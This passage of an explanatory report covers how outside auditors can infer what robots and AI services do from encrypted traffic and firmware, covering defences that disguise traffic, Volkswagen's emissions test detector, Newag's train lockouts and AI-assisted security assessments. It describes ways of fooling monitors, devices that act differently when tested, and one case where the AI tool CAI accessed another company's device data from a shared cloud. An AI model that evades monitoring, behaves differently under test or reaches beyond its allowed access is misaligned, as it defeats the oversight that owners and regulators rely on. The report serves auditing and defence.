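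The most useful features described bursts, which are runs of consecutive packets in the same direction. The server sent each piece of text as soon as the model produced it, so the bursts partly reflected how the model divides text and how fast it works, but they may also have reflected the server software. The size of the smallest burst in a response hardly varied for any given model and took eight different values across the ten models. The researchers think this could come from details such as the metadata the server attaches to messages, and they describe the result as a fingerprint of the whole deployed system. An auditor who relied on such a fingerprint could mistake a change in the server software for a change of model.

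Identifying which of six kinds of prompt had been sent, including summarisation, code generation and mathematical reasoning, was harder. The paper's abstract gives an accuracy of 76.7%, but the detailed results give 67.4% for prompts the classifier had not seen, based only on the responses. Guessing would give 16.7%. Request sizes alone were informative because the summarisation prompts were much longer than the others, but an auditor couldn't count on such a difference in real use.

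Pouryousef and colleagues also recorded traffic from teams of two to five agents working on ten kinds of task, such as fixing software bugs and analysing contracts. In the abstract, they report 2,838 runs and an accuracy of up to 90.7% in identifying the task, while in the body of the paper they report 3,970 usable recordings and accuracies of 85% to 86%. With traffic from only one agent in the team, the classifier identified the task correctly 66.5% of the time when the agents communicated directly and 78% when a central planner coordinated them. This suggests that an auditor may not need to observe every connection.

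However, the classifier was much less accurate on teams organised differently from those it was trained on. It was right 83% of the time when the training and test teams were organised in the same way, but 52% of the time when it was trained on one kind of organisation and tested on the other. That is still well above the 10% expected from guessing, but it would be a poor basis for accusing a company.

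### Unfamiliar and rare activities

Most of these results come from closed-world tests, with two exceptions. When Zhang and colleagues added agents that AgentPrint had never seen, its median F1 score stayed above 0.80, compared with more than 0.85 without them. Shah and colleagues ran a smaller test, naming some of their seven movements and grouping the rest as unknown. When movement along the X axis was the only named one, the classifier found 99% of those movements, but only 54% of the movements it gave that label were along the X axis. Because the unknown movements came from the same seven, this test was much easier than identifying movements in a home, where a robot might carry laundry, get stuck or play with a dog.

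The tests also made it easier for the classifiers to find the actions. Pouryousef and colleagues assumed that the observer knows where each exchange or task begins and ends, and used recorded start and end times to cut their traces. The robot-arm researchers also knew when each action took place. An auditor who watches a robot all day has a continuous stream of packets, and may have to divide it into fixed-length windows and test each one.

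This makes false alarms a serious problem, because most windows won't contain the action the auditor is looking for. Suppose a classifier detects the action in 97% of the windows that contain it, and gives a false alarm in 3% of the windows that don't. Suppose also that the action occurs in 1 of every 1,000 windows. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that an alarm is correct is

(0.97 × 0.001) / (0.97 × 0.001 + 0.03 × 0.999) ≈ 0.031

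or about 3%. With ten-second windows, there are 8,640 windows in a day, and the action would occur in about nine of them. The auditor would get around 8 correct alarms and 259 false ones. If the action occurred in a quarter of the windows, as each of the Kinova arm's four actions did in its dataset, about 92% of alarms would be correct. For a rare action, the auditor would need to reduce false alarms to about 0.1% of windows just to make half the alarms correct.

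Requiring an alarm in two consecutive windows would raise the share of correct alarms to about 51% if the action always lasted for two windows and the classifier's errors were independent. But the errors are probably not independent, because a software download that resembles the action in one window may well continue into the next.

An auditor can still use an alarm to decide which ten minutes of video to watch or which function to test again by hand. On its own, an alarm is weak evidence for a conduct claim. A lack of alarms is even weaker evidence for an absence claim, because the classifier may never have learned to recognize the prohibited activity.

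### When decisions don't cross the network

Both robot arms were unusually easy to study because they received their commands over the network. If a robot runs its policy on its own computer, the commands to its joints stay inside its body, and an observer at the router can't record them. *Detecting Shadow AI* describes the same problem on office computers, where network monitoring can't detect a language model that runs locally.

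Such a robot may still send telemetry, maps or camera images, which can show that it is active, as with the Roomba. But this traffic is only a side effect of what the robot does, so the maker could change either how the robot moves or how often it reports its status without affecting the other.

An observer can see more of the decision-making if the policy runs on a remote server. The robot has to send its observations and receive a chunk of actions at each inference, so an observer might be able to tell when each decision is made. It would be much harder to tell which actions the server chose, since two chunks with the same number of actions could be nearly the same size.

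An auditor may not know which of these arrangements a robot uses. If the robot sends and receives almost no data during a long task, its policy probably runs onboard. Heavy traffic is harder to interpret because the robot could be uploading video for reasons other than remote inference. *Detecting Shadow AI* shows a similar difficulty in telling software agents from their "behavioural twins", which are the same programs connected to a service that doesn't use AI. Two detection rules based on the programs' behaviour wrongly flagged every twin. The paper's own detector flagged none of them, largely because it checked which service each program contacted. That check would be less useful for a robot whose maker handles telemetry, video and inference through the same server.

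Knowing whether a person or a policy is controlling a robot would be especially valuable, since a video often can't show this. None of the robot studies above directly tests whether traffic can reveal it. Alipour-Fanid and colleagues come closest. Their method relies on the link between a drone and its controller, so they expect it to be ineffective against an autonomous drone that needs no ground station, but they did not compare piloted flights with autonomous ones.

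The robot-arm studies don't provide this comparison either. Tang and colleagues say remote operation and scripted control produce different traffic patterns, but they recorded only scripted control. Shah and colleagues call their arm teleoperated, but a program sent its movement commands at set intervals, so the traffic did not include a human operator's hesitations and corrections.

For a home robot such as NEO, an auditor would also have to distinguish remote control from remote supervision. An employee needs live video whether controlling the robot or only watching it work, and the owner may also be watching through the app, so heavy video traffic doesn't show which of these is happening. Low traffic would be more informative, because if NEO emptied a dishwasher while all its links together carried too little data for live video, someone was very unlikely to be controlling it through its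 cameras.

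## How traffic inference is defeated

Fingerprinting works because different activities produce different patterns of packets, so a defence has to make those patterns more alike. Researchers have developed such defences mainly to protect users from eavesdroppers.

### Padding and constant-rate sending

*Structural Decomposability of Encrypted Traffic Side-Channel Leakage* (2026) classifies defences by whether they alter the size, timing or direction of packets. Padding adds meaningless bytes so that packets of different lengths look the same. Delays change when packets leave. Dummy packets, which the receiver discards, affect several properties at once.

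The most thorough defence is constant-rate sending, in which a device sends packets of one size on a fixed schedule, whether or not it has anything to report. *Spying on the Smart Home* (2017) describes the trade-off between delay and extra traffic. If the device produces data faster than the schedule allows, packets wait in a queue, and if it produces data more slowly, dummy packets fill the gaps. Suppose a robot produces ten packets in one second and then nothing for nine seconds. Sending ten packets a second causes almost no delay but takes 100 packets to deliver ten. Sending one packet a second needs no dummies, but the last packet leaves nine seconds late.

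Cheaper defences leave some information in the pattern. Liu, Cheng and Liu (2026), in *The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic*, proved that this is unavoidable in systems that put efficiency first. Their lower bound is

I(X;Y) ≥ (1 / (2 ln 2)) · (ρ(Δ − 2LC) / 2)²

Here I(X;Y) is the information, in bits, that the observed traffic Y carries about the activity X. Δ is the average difference between two activities in some feature of their messages, such as length, before encryption. C is how much, on average, the system distorts the pattern before it reaches the network, L is how strongly distortion can affect the feature, and ρ is the share of the difference that the observer's equipment preserves. If Δ is 0.8, C is 0.1, and L and ρ are both 1, the traffic carries at least 0.065 bits, out of a maximum of 1 bit for two equally likely activities.

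The bound applies only when C is smaller than Δ/2L, which is 0.4 in this example. Efficiency normally keeps C low, but a maker who accepts enough extra traffic or delay can raise it above that limit. The theorem therefore gives an auditor no guarantee about a robot whose maker is determined to hide its activity.

Partial protection for website traffic adds fairly little overhead. Liu and colleagues cite one defence that adds about 31% to bandwidth and 34% to delay, and another, from 2025, that cut a classifier's accuracy to 48.3% while adding 18% to bandwidth. The overhead measured for robot arms is far higher.

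### What it costs to disguise a robot arm

Tang and colleagues tested two defences on their 200 recordings of the Kinova arm. Their classifier had identified the arm's four actions with 97% accuracy. The first defence, padding alone, still left accuracy at about 70% when it added about 700% to the bandwidth, bringing traffic to about eight times the original. Only the heaviest padding they tried reduced accuracy to about 40%.

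The second defence was modified constant-rate sending. It used dummy packets and a standard packet size, but left some long packets intact where splitting them would have delayed the arm too much. This reduced accuracy to 31%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, but used 478 times the bandwidth.

It is unclear which sending interval these last two figures belong to. Tang and colleagues attribute both to sending a packet every 0.01 seconds. But they also report that at 0.01 and 0.001 seconds, accuracy fell below 40% only with heavy padding, while at 0.0001 seconds it fell to about 30% regardless of padding. Their 2025 conference version has the same inconsistency.

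The traffic overhead doesn't fit an interval of 0.01 seconds well either. At that interval the defence would send 100 packets a second, or about 100 kilobytes if each packet holds 1,000 bytes. For this to be 478 times the original traffic, the arm and its controller would normally have exchanged only about 210 bytes a second. That is two typical packets, or four if the defence sent at this rate in both directions. Yet one recording includes about two seconds of a gripper command that averages 80 packets a second. Even spread over 30 seconds, the longest any recording lasted, that command alone comes to more than five packets a second. A shorter interval seems more likely, but the published numbers aren't enough to determine which one.

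The same group found padding even less effective on a second arm. In *Uncovering Robot Joint-Level Controller Actions from Encrypted Network Traffic*, Tang, Barradas and colleagues had a Sawyer robot arm perform the same four kinds of action, with motions supplied by a person moving a smartphone. They commanded the joints by position, velocity or torque, and recorded 400 traces for each method. Without a defence, their best classifier identified the action correctly 80.5% to 83.2% of the time. They then simulated padding every command to the same size, which increased bandwidth by 301% to 495%. The classifier was still right 72.9% to 78.8% of the time, probably because the number of packets and the total volume still differed between actions.

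### Delay and duration

Robot arm traffic is hard to disguise partly because the arms tolerate so little delay, whereas a web page that loads a third more slowly is only a nuisance. The Kinova arm's control loop runs 1,000 times a second, and the arm can't start its next action until a whole command and the feedback on it have arrived. Delaying joint commands by even milliseconds can make a robot stop or its controller become unstable, according to the Sawyer study. A defence that can't delay packets has to rely on padding and dummy packets, so it uses much more bandwidth.

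The duration of an action can also reveal which action it was. The Kinova recordings lasted between 5 and 30 seconds, and the constant-rate defence did not hide when each action ended. Tang and colleagues think this explains why accuracy stayed near 30%. The effect is small and may be due to chance, since 31% accuracy is 62 correct answers out of 200, against 50 expected from guessing, and a gap of 12 is only about twice the standard deviation. A maker could hide duration by sending dummy traffic after each action, or all day, but this would use more bandwidth.

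These difficulties mostly affect robots that receive their commands over the network. A robot that runs its policy on board may send only telemetry, which can usually be delayed by a few seconds. *Keeping the Smart Home Private with Smart(er) IoT Traffic Shaping* (2018) concludes that constant-rate sending works efficiently for devices that tolerate long delays or already send at a fairly steady rate.

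The extra bandwidth may not deter such a robot's maker either. At 478 times the bandwidth, the Hookii lawnmower's telemetry session would have totaled about 271 megabytes, or 7.5 kilobytes a second over ten hours, which an ordinary home connection could easily carry. So the robots whose traffic researchers have found takes a lot of bandwidth to disguise are not the ones an auditor is most likely to find in a home.

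### Household devices and language-model services

Constant-rate sending adds more traffic when it has to cover devices that respond to people. In the laboratory home described in *Keeping the Smart Home Private with Smart(er) IoT Traffic Shaping*, keeping delays short enough for the devices to remain minimally usable took about 40 kilobytes of extra traffic a second, or about 3.5 gigabytes a day.

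A scheme that uses less bandwidth sends at a constant rate only when a device is active and during some randomly chosen periods, so an observer can't easily tell when the device is really active. *Classification of Encrypted IoT Traffic Despite Padding and Shaping* (Engelberg and Wool, 2021) simulated this scheme, with random padding, on recordings of 14 household devices, including a Roomba. The paper's classifier compared how often each packet size occurred. After training on three hours of similarly disguised traffic, it correctly matched all 14 devices to half-hour recordings from a different day, but only six when it used timing alone.

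Coarser padding, which gives many packets the same size, did not stop the classifier from recognising a device that was active alone. The padding worked better when several devices shared a router and the observer saw only their combined traffic. The classifier then identified the exact set of active devices in 8% of cases, compared with 75% under random padding.

An auditor usually knows which robot is under examination, so recognising the device is of little use. Detecting when the robot was busy, even if dummy traffic disguised its activity, could help more. Engelberg and Wool distinguished one-second windows of pure dummy traffic from windows with real activity with 81% accuracy, but at that rate about 11 seconds in every minute of continuous traffic would be mislabelled. They also accept that their method would fail if every device sent traffic at a fully constant rate, because only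 the number of active devices would remain visible.

Pouryousef and colleagues tested two light countermeasures for language-model services, neither of which changes the network protocol. Adding instructions around a prompt without changing its meaning cut their classifier's accuracy in identifying the model from 93.2% to 69.5%, compared with 10% for guessing. Varying the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's wording is, cut it to between 75.0% and 88.8%. The classifier was trained on traffic without these changes, so an observer who trained on more varied traffic might recover some of the lost accuracy.

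They removed all information about packet sizes and data volumes from their classifier's input, though they did not test padding on teams of AI agents. The classifier still identified which of ten tasks a team was doing 54.0% of the time when the agents communicated directly, and 58.7% when a central planner coordinated them. With all the information, it was right about 85% of the time. The order and timing of requests, responses and pauses seem to reveal a good deal on their own. A robot that consults a remote model might produce a similar traffic pattern, though nobody appears to have measured this.

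### Sending data by another route

A device can also use a link that the auditor isn't recording, such as the Hookii mower's 4G modem. This uses no extra bandwidth, and the maker may have chosen the link for ordinary reasons, such as letting a lawnmower work beyond the range of home Wi-Fi.

An auditor who sees only part of the traffic can still learn from it if it depends on the same task as the rest. This is why Pouryousef and colleagues could often identify a team's task from one agent's connection. But if a robot sends battery levels over Wi-Fi and pictures through a modem, an auditor who sees only the Wi-Fi traffic will probably learn nothing about the pictures.

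Tor, an anonymity network, sends encrypted traffic through three relays in fixed-size units. An auditor at the router would see the address of the first relay instead of the final destination. When Shah and colleagues sent their robot arm's commands through Tor, their success rate at recognising its four warehouse jobs fell from 84–97% to 45–51%, still about twice what guessing would give.

With Tor, the classifier found 8% of vertical movements, down from 63%, but 88% of movements along the Y axis, up from 54%. Packets generally took less than a second, which Shah and colleagues consider acceptable for many uses but possibly not for critical ones.

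### The conflict between privacy and auditing

These defences create a problem for outside audits, which follows from three premises:

1. A protection that hides a robot's activity from an eavesdropper also hides it from an auditor who watches the same traffic.
2. Makers have good reasons to adopt such protections.
3. Once they do, a robot that secretly uploads pictures can produce the same traffic as one that doesn't.

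If all three are true, uniform traffic is weak evidence that a robot is behaving well. Silence on one link is also weak evidence, since the robot may have sent the data over another link or recognised that it was being tested.

Whether disguising a robot's traffic also prevents its owner from auditing it depends on where the disguise is applied. *A Comprehensive Survey on Smart Home IoT Fingerprinting* (2025) points out that a router can disguise traffic only from observers outside the home, while a device that disguises its own traffic hides it from local observers as well. If the router disguises the traffic, an owner can record the original pattern before the router changes it. The survey also describes a scheme that adds dummy packets only to the Wi-Fi link between a device and its access point. This would confuse a neighbour monitoring the Wi-Fi, but an owner recording on the internet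 side of the access point would still see the ordinary traffic. Privacy protection therefore doesn't have to conflict with auditing, but it does when the maker builds it into the robot.

The Waterloo researchers who studied the Kinova and Sawyer arms warn that a care robot's traffic could reveal a patient's medication or physical therapy. One of them, Yue Hu, suggested in Assembly Magazine that designers could change the timing of a robot's programming interface or use an algorithm to reshape its traffic. A maker who followed this advice would protect patients but also make the robot harder to audit.

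How much the third premise matters depends on how common the protections are. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a robot secretly uploads pictures, and then sees constant-rate traffic. If honest and dishonest makers are equally likely to use it, the estimate should stay at 10%. If 5% of honest makers and 20% of dishonest ones used it, the estimate should rise to

(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 0.31

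or 31%. Disguised traffic might be a reason for suspicion while few makers use it, but it would stop being one if it became normal good practice.

Heavy padding is itself visible. An auditor who sees a robot send identical packets at identical intervals all night can justifiably report that it disguises its traffic, and can avoid mistaking the uniformity for inactivity. The pattern doesn't reveal what the packets contain, but it gives the auditor a specific question to put to the maker.

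The byte count still limits how much data could have left over the watched link, but padding makes this limit much less useful because an observer can't tell dummy packets from real ones. At the 40 kilobytes a second that the laboratory home needed, supposed dummy packets could have carried the Hookii mower's whole 206-megabyte map in about 86 minutes.

A slow schedule avoids much of this problem. A robot limited to one 100-byte packet a second could send at most 8.64 megabytes a day over that link, so it would need almost 24 days to upload the map uncompressed and could not stream live video. An eavesdropper would learn very little from its traffic, and an auditor could still rule out large uploads over that link.

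## What firmware analysis can establish

A maker can disguise a robot's traffic without changing what the robot can do. An auditor with a readable copy of the firmware can learn which servers the robot can contact, what it can send and under what conditions, so firmware is usually the best outside evidence for capability claims. It can also reveal a trigger, a specific condition under which a device behaves differently than usual.

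### From a memory chip to readable code

The auditor first needs an image, a copy of the firmware in one file. Felix Domke, who has analysed Volkswagen's engine software, also described this as the first step when he gave a talk on car software (transcript on Amara). An image can come from the device's memory chips, an update file or a website for repair shops. If the robot depends on a phone app, the app is often easier to get and may contain much of the same information about commands and servers.

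The auditor then unpacks the image into its parts. A robot that runs Linux, such as the Hookii lawnmower, has ordinary folders of programs and settings. An engine controller may have only a long block of machine code and tables of numbers, with no file names to indicate what each part does.

An auditor can learn from a robot's settings before reading any code. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found that encryption for the telemetry connection was explicitly switched off in the Hookii's configuration, so the readable traffic was not the result of a temporary fault. Besides the American server that received the telemetry, they found the address of a test server in China, though finding an address on a robot doesn't show that the robot ever sent anything there.

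Unpacking also shows which model files are present and how large they are, though working out what a model would make the robot do is much harder. At two bytes per parameter, the 10-million-parameter network in Figure's humanoid would take up about 20 megabytes, and a model with 7 billion parameters about 14 gigabytes. If a robot that follows spoken instructions has only 20 megabytes of model files, it probably sends the harder work to a server.

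Static analysis means reading a program without running it. A disassembler translates the machine code into processor instructions, and a decompiler reconstructs something closer to the original source code. An auditor can, for example, start at the code that reads the camera and trace the image to a file or a network connection. They can also see which conditions must hold for an upload to happen. Because static analysis covers code that rarely runs, it can find an upload that thirty days of monitoring the robot would miss.

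But code may not work, or the rest of the program may never use it. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues used the decompiled phone app for the Hypershell X, a powered exoskeleton that helps people walk, to list 177 commands for controlling the device over Bluetooth. They also found a calculation that might reverse a motor setting, which could endanger the wearer, but they did not confirm this with a working test.

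An auditor can test whether a capability found in the code works by running the code, either on the device or in an emulator, a program that imitates the device's processor. For the HOBOT window cleaner, researchers tried 16 commands they had reconstructed from its app, including ones for movement and spraying water, and confirmed that they worked. This is stronger evidence of a capability than reading the code, but only for the commands and conditions they tried. Emulation is often difficult for robots because a control program may stop if it gets no replies from motors and sensors.

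### Encrypted images and logic in the cloud

Encryption can stop an auditor at the unpacking stage. A maker can encrypt the firmware and keep the key inside the processor, which decrypts the firmware at start-up and never releases the key. An auditor who copies the memory chip then gets bytes that look random, and may learn little beyond the firmware's size. If every robot has its own key, extracting one robot's key doesn't let the auditor decrypt the firmware of the others. Makers have ordinary reasons to encrypt firmware, such as preventing competitors from copying it.

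Weak security often gives auditors another way to access firmware. The researchers reached the Hookii mower's files through a debugging service that required no password. Fixing such a flaw protects customers but also blocks auditors, so privacy and auditing conflict for firmware as they do for network traffic.

Even a perfect copy of the firmware doesn't include the programs on the maker's servers. *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (Modern Robotics & A.I., 2026) describes an example involving Shark vacuums. Each connected vacuum held a digital certificate for Amazon's cloud, with permissions so broad that someone with one vacuum's certificate could send commands to others in the same cloud region. A researcher who goes by tokay0 tested this on two vacuums he had bought and got remote control of the second. On models with a camera, remote control included live video.

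In 24 hours watching one region, tokay0 saw more than 1.5 million Shark serial numbers. About 674,000 of those vacuums sent the kind of reply associated with the command feature, but this doesn't mean that anyone took control of them. SharkNinja fixed the problem in its cloud in July 2026, without owners having to install anything. An auditor comparing a vacuum's firmware before and after the fix might have found no difference, even though the fix changed who could control the camera.

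Fortune (2026) discussed a case in which Sammy Azdoufal gained access to about 7,000 robot vacuums, and recommended granting only the minimum necessary access rights because the damage from stolen credentials can otherwise be devastating. An auditor can find a credential in the firmware, but generally has to query the server to learn what the credential permits, which raises legal problems if the server also controls other people's robots.

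### Volkswagen's test detector

In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of circumventing its emissions tests. Measurements had shown that some of the company's diesel cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides on the road than in the laboratory, in some cases up to 40 times the permitted amount. The measurements did not establish the reason for the difference. In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues (2017) found the explanation in the engine firmware.

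Software can easily recognise a laboratory emissions test because the car stands on rollers and follows a published schedule of speeds. One American test lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 17.77 kilometres, with the same stops and accelerations every time. Carmakers can therefore program the engine to run cleanly during the test and differently at other times. Regulators use the term "defeat device" for a mechanism that weakens emission controls in normal driving, with exceptions for purposes such as protecting the engine.

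The Volkswagens used a Bosch engine controller called the EDC17. Contag and colleagues got some firmware images from car-tuning enthusiasts and others from erWin, Volkswagen's website for repair shops. They also obtained Bosch documents, circulated among the same enthusiasts, that described the software's functions. They couldn't be certain the documents were authentic, so they checked that key parts matched the code.

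The test detector had a harmless name, the "customer-specific acoustic condition". When the engine started, the software went into test mode if temperatures and air pressure were within certain limits, which they usually were. It then compared the distance d(t) that the car had covered after t seconds with several stored profiles, each made up of a lower curve L and an upper curve U. The car continued to match profile i as long as

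Lᵢ(t) ≤ d(t) ≤ Uᵢ(t)

held at every moment since the start. Suppose a profile allows between 5 and 6 kilometres after ten minutes. A car that has covered 8 kilometres by then no longer matches, and can't match that profile again on the same trip. Once the car had failed to match every profile, the software switched to normal driving mode.

The engine therefore ran in its clean mode until the software could rule out a test. Staying in that mode on the road by mistake did the maker little harm, but leaving it during a test could have exposed the cheating.

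In normal driving mode, the software could change the fuel injection and how much exhaust gas it recirculated through the engine. Recirculating more gas reduces nitrogen oxides but produces more soot, which wears out the particle filter. According to a complaint by New York's attorney general, the filter could last only 50,000 miles at normal load, but Volkswagen had to meet a 120,000-mile standard. Volkswagen therefore had a plausible motive to recirculate less gas in normal driving.

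The researchers also used old firmware versions to trace the device's history. The earliest version they examined, from 2005, had no distance profiles. The number rose to five by 2007, seven by 2009 and ten by December 2014. The December 2014 version for some Passats also checked whether the driver turned the steering wheel, which is unnecessary when a car is tested on rollers. California's regulator was already investigating Volkswagen's emissions by then.

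### Searching 963 images

To look for the device in other versions, Contag and colleagues wrote a program called CurveDiff. It used static analysis because they couldn't easily run the engine firmware in an emulator. CurveDiff works in four steps:

1. It disassembles an image and rewrites the code so that each variable gets its value in only one place. This makes it possible to trace where any value comes from.
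2. It finds every place where the code looks up a value on a stored curve.
3. It pairs look-ups that use the same input but different curves, and whose results meet in the same comparison. A check that a distance lies between two limits has this structure.
4. It extracts the two curves and compares them with published emissions tests, after converting the tests' speeds into distances. It ignores the last 10% of each test, because some versions switched modes shortly before the end.

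The researchers tried to analyse 963 images and succeeded with 924, at an average of 105 seconds each. CurveDiff found a potential defeat device in 406 images (44%). At least one profile was active in 333 of these, while the settings disabled every profile in the other 73. The test detector could affect exhaust recirculation in at least 268 images, and the settings showed that it did so in 247.

The code was present in 406 firmware images, but it was usable as a test detector in only 333, and an image is a software version rather than a car. Reporting "406 cheating engines" would therefore overstate the finding. The researchers matched versions to car models through online spare-parts catalogues, which may contain errors, and some of the active profiles didn't match any test they knew.

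The 518 analysed images without a detection could still contain defeat devices, as the Fiat 500X shows. In February 2016, Fiat Chrysler stated that its diesel cars had no mechanism for detecting a laboratory test. Contag and colleagues looked for Volkswagen's device in the 500X and found no sign of it. But when they read the firmware by hand, they saw that it reduced how often it cleaned the catalyst that traps nitrogen oxides once the engine had run for a little under half an hour, about the length of a standard test. CurveDiff can't detect this because the car's firmware uses only a timer. Fiat Chrysler had not acknowledged a defeat device when the paper came out, although results from Germany's vehicle authority agreed with the main findings.

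Both devices show why firmware analysis is much better at proving that something is present than that it is absent. Once the researchers knew what Volkswagen's device looked like, they could find it in hundreds of firmware versions, taking minutes for each. They had no comparable method for finding a device that nobody had described yet.

The researchers could not assign responsibility from the code alone. Bosch wrote the software and the carmakers set its parameters, according to documents, court filings and press reports. Contag and colleagues found strong evidence that Bosch created both devices and that Volkswagen and Fiat enabled them. Volkswagen also admitted using them. Kirill Levchenko, one of the researchers, drew a lesson for regulators in a UC San Diego news release: "Dynamometer testing is just not enough anymore." A dynamometer is the set of rollers that a car stands on during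 the test.

### Newag's trains

A Polish dispute over trains is less settled. The regional railway Koleje Dolnośląskie had contracted an independent repair company, SPS Mieczkowski, rather than the manufacturer, Newag, to inspect its Impuls trains. According to RailTarget, when SPS tried to use a working train to tow one that was taking up space in its workshop, the working train stopped too. Another Impuls stopped in similar circumstances at a workshop in Szczecin. With more than half of the trains out of service, the railway had to change its timetable.

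Newag said that a "safety system" had blocked the trains, but the 20,000 pages of documentation didn't mention one. SPS faced a penalty of several thousand zloty a day, so it hired Dragon Sector, a group of security researchers.

In December 2023, Dragon Sector announced that it had unlocked the trains after two months of analysis. Railway Supply quotes the group as saying it was confident that Newag had deliberately interfered with the software, causing forced failures. Dragon Sector has said publicly that the conditions for these failures include a satellite position at a competitor's workshop and a long period without moving.

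If the group read the code correctly, this is strong evidence of a trigger. Trains could stop in a workshop for many reasons, including the workshop's own mistakes, but it's hard to think of a safety reason for checking whether a train is at a competitor's premises. Railway Supply also mentions problems with other railways' Impuls trains, which make it less likely that SPS caused the failures.

Newag denies the accusation. *Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins* (Krechetov and Savenkova, 2024) reports that in July 2024 Newag sued SPS and Dragon Sector at the District Court of Warsaw for defamation and copyright infringement. Newag estimated the damage to its reputation at €1.37 million, according to *IT Scandal Surrounding Newag Trains* (Railway Supply, 2024). It is unclear whether the court or a Polish regulator has since reached a decision.

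The origin of the code matters more in the Newag case than it did in Volkswagen's, because Volkswagen admitted using its defeat device and many of the firmware images came from its own website. Dragon Sector's evidence came from trains that had already reached another company's workshop, and the group was working for that company. A copy of a train's software can show that a condition exists, but not who put it there. An independent expert's comparison of that copy with the versions in Newag's archive would be far more convincing than either side's account.

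### How much cheaper AI makes the work

Most people who wonder what their vacuum is doing could not afford two months of work like Dragon Sector's. AI tools are making such work cheaper, though the published evidence is a poor guide to how much. The March 2026 study by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues is the most relevant because it covers household robots. Their tool, CAI, found 38 vulnerabilities: 9 in the Hookii mower, 12 in the Hypershell exoskeleton and 17 in the HOBOT window cleaner. The researchers rated 30 of them as high or critical on a standard scoring system.

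CAI was given each robot's name and access to it, but no documentation. The work took about 7 hours. The researchers estimate that experts would have needed 33 hours, almost five times as long, but they describe their timings as approximate and not controlled. According to the abstract, the same discoveries would previously have taken months, which is hard to reconcile with 33 hours even if several specialists had shared the work.

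Only the exoskeleton results can be compared with an actual human-led assessment, in which an outside team obtained similar results in about 5 hours. That suggests the robots were fairly easy targets, with or without AI.

The researchers' commercial interest matters here too, because Alias Robotics makes CAI and sells robot security. IOActive (2026), a security company that employs one of the researchers, said that the old barrier of specialised knowledge "no longer exists". The study doesn't test this, because human operators guided the assessments and stepped in for safety reasons. If these operators were robot-security specialists, as seems likely, a beginner with the same tool might do considerably worse.

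Even with these reservations, a large fall in cost seems likely and should help outside auditors. CAI's assessments also found the Hookii mower's automatic uploads and stored maps, which matter to an owner even if no one ever attacks the mower.

Tools that look for crashes or missing passwords may not detect a defeat device, because it works as its maker intended, whereas a vulnerability is usually a mistake. Anthropic researchers ran a closer test by looking for logic bugs, which make software do the wrong thing without crashing. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., Claude models that got no hints found 11 of 21 known historical bugs in December 2026. They also found new ones, including more than a hundred in one part of the Linux kernel. Since the models missed 10 of the 21 known bugs, an auditor can't treat a search that finds nothing as proof that a robot's firmware contains nothing objectionable.

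Findings from AI tools also need checking. During the HOBOT assessment, CAI once retrieved information about another company's air conditioner from a shared cloud platform, but couldn't reproduce the result later. Two of the 12 exoskeleton vulnerabilities came only from reading code, without a working test.

### What the vulnerability database counts

On 2 December 2026, the Robotic Hacking Community launched an open database of disclosed weaknesses in robots, drones and their AI software. Modern Robotics & A.I. summarised the publishers' first analysis, which uses data up to 16 November:

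| Finding | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker can act over a network or from nearby | 897 of 1,134 assessed | 79.1% |
| Robot weakness open to network attack with no login or user action | 167 of 255 | 65.5% |
| Robot weakness with confirmed evidence of a fix | 127 of 255 | 49.8% |
| Robot weakness that could seriously affect physical safety | 81 of 255 | 31.8% |

Only 8 of the assessed records required someone to touch the hardware. For AI software, the share with confirmed evidence of a fix was 90%, far higher than for robots. The judgement about physical safety is the publishers' own and doesn't mean anyone has carried out such attacks.

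The security firm VicOne helped build the database, and CTFtime lists researchers from its LAB R7 as the organisers of the related Robotic Hacking Village. VicOne sells security, so it benefits when robots look insecure. That doesn't make the counts wrong, but they cover published weaknesses rather than robots. They therefore depend on which machines researchers chose to examine, and perhaps on a preference for attacks that work from a distance. Half of the weaknesses have no recorded fix, but some makers may have fixed theirs without announcing it.

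Such lists are also incomplete because some researchers don't register the vulnerabilities they find. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues chose not to request standard identification numbers for their 38 vulnerabilities because they doubt that the numbering system leads to fixes. Hypershell told them that it was not accepting outside security research. Alias Robotics' *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database* describes an earlier community list with a 90-day deadline for disclosing new vulnerabilities. Auditors can benefit from checking a robot's firmware version against these databases, but a robot with no entries may never have been examined.

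### Legal permission to examine firmware

In the United States, the main copyright obstacle is Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. It prohibits people from bypassing technical protection on copyrighted works, including the software in a robot they own. The Librarian of Congress grants exemptions every three years, and the current ones run from October 2024 to October 2027.

One exemption covers good-faith security research on a lawfully acquired device, or on a computer whose owner or operator has given permission. The researcher must be testing, investigating or correcting a security flaw, and must work in a setting designed to avoid harm. The exemption does not protect researchers from liability under other laws, such as the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which restricts access to other people's computers. It covers the bypassing itself, but not distributing tools for it.

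These terms fit a search for security flaws, such as a missing password, better than a search for a defeat device. An undisclosed upload may count as a security flaw, but software that recognises an emissions test arguably doesn't make a car less secure. In 2024, the Librarian of Congress also declined to create a separate exemption for research on bias and other harmful behaviour in generative AI.

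European law puts more weight on whether the person is a lawful user of the software. In *Top System* (2021), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a lawful purchaser of a program may decompile it without a separate licence from the maker to correct errors that affect its operation. This includes disabling a function that interferes with the program. The decompiling must be necessary for the correction, and the purchaser must respect any relevant contract terms.

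The *Top System* ruling seems to cover a train that its own software has disabled, but Newag disputes this. In *Biala ksiega chronologia* (2025), its account of the dispute, Newag argues that only an entitled holder of the software may decompile it, and that Dragon Sector, SPS and the railway were not entitled holders. It says the railway never bought a licence for the control software. Newag also states in its copyright suit that the researchers installed no modified software, perhaps to show that they corrected no errors and so can't rely on the ruling.

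If the court accepted the argument about licences, a company could buy a train and still have no right to find out why it won't start. Robot owners in the EU could have the same problem if a maker sold them the machine but claimed they had never acquired the right to use its software.

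## Whether the code examined is the code that runs

An auditor usually copies firmware from one device on one day. To apply a finding about that copy to a fleet, they also need to know that the other devices run the same firmware and will still run it next month.

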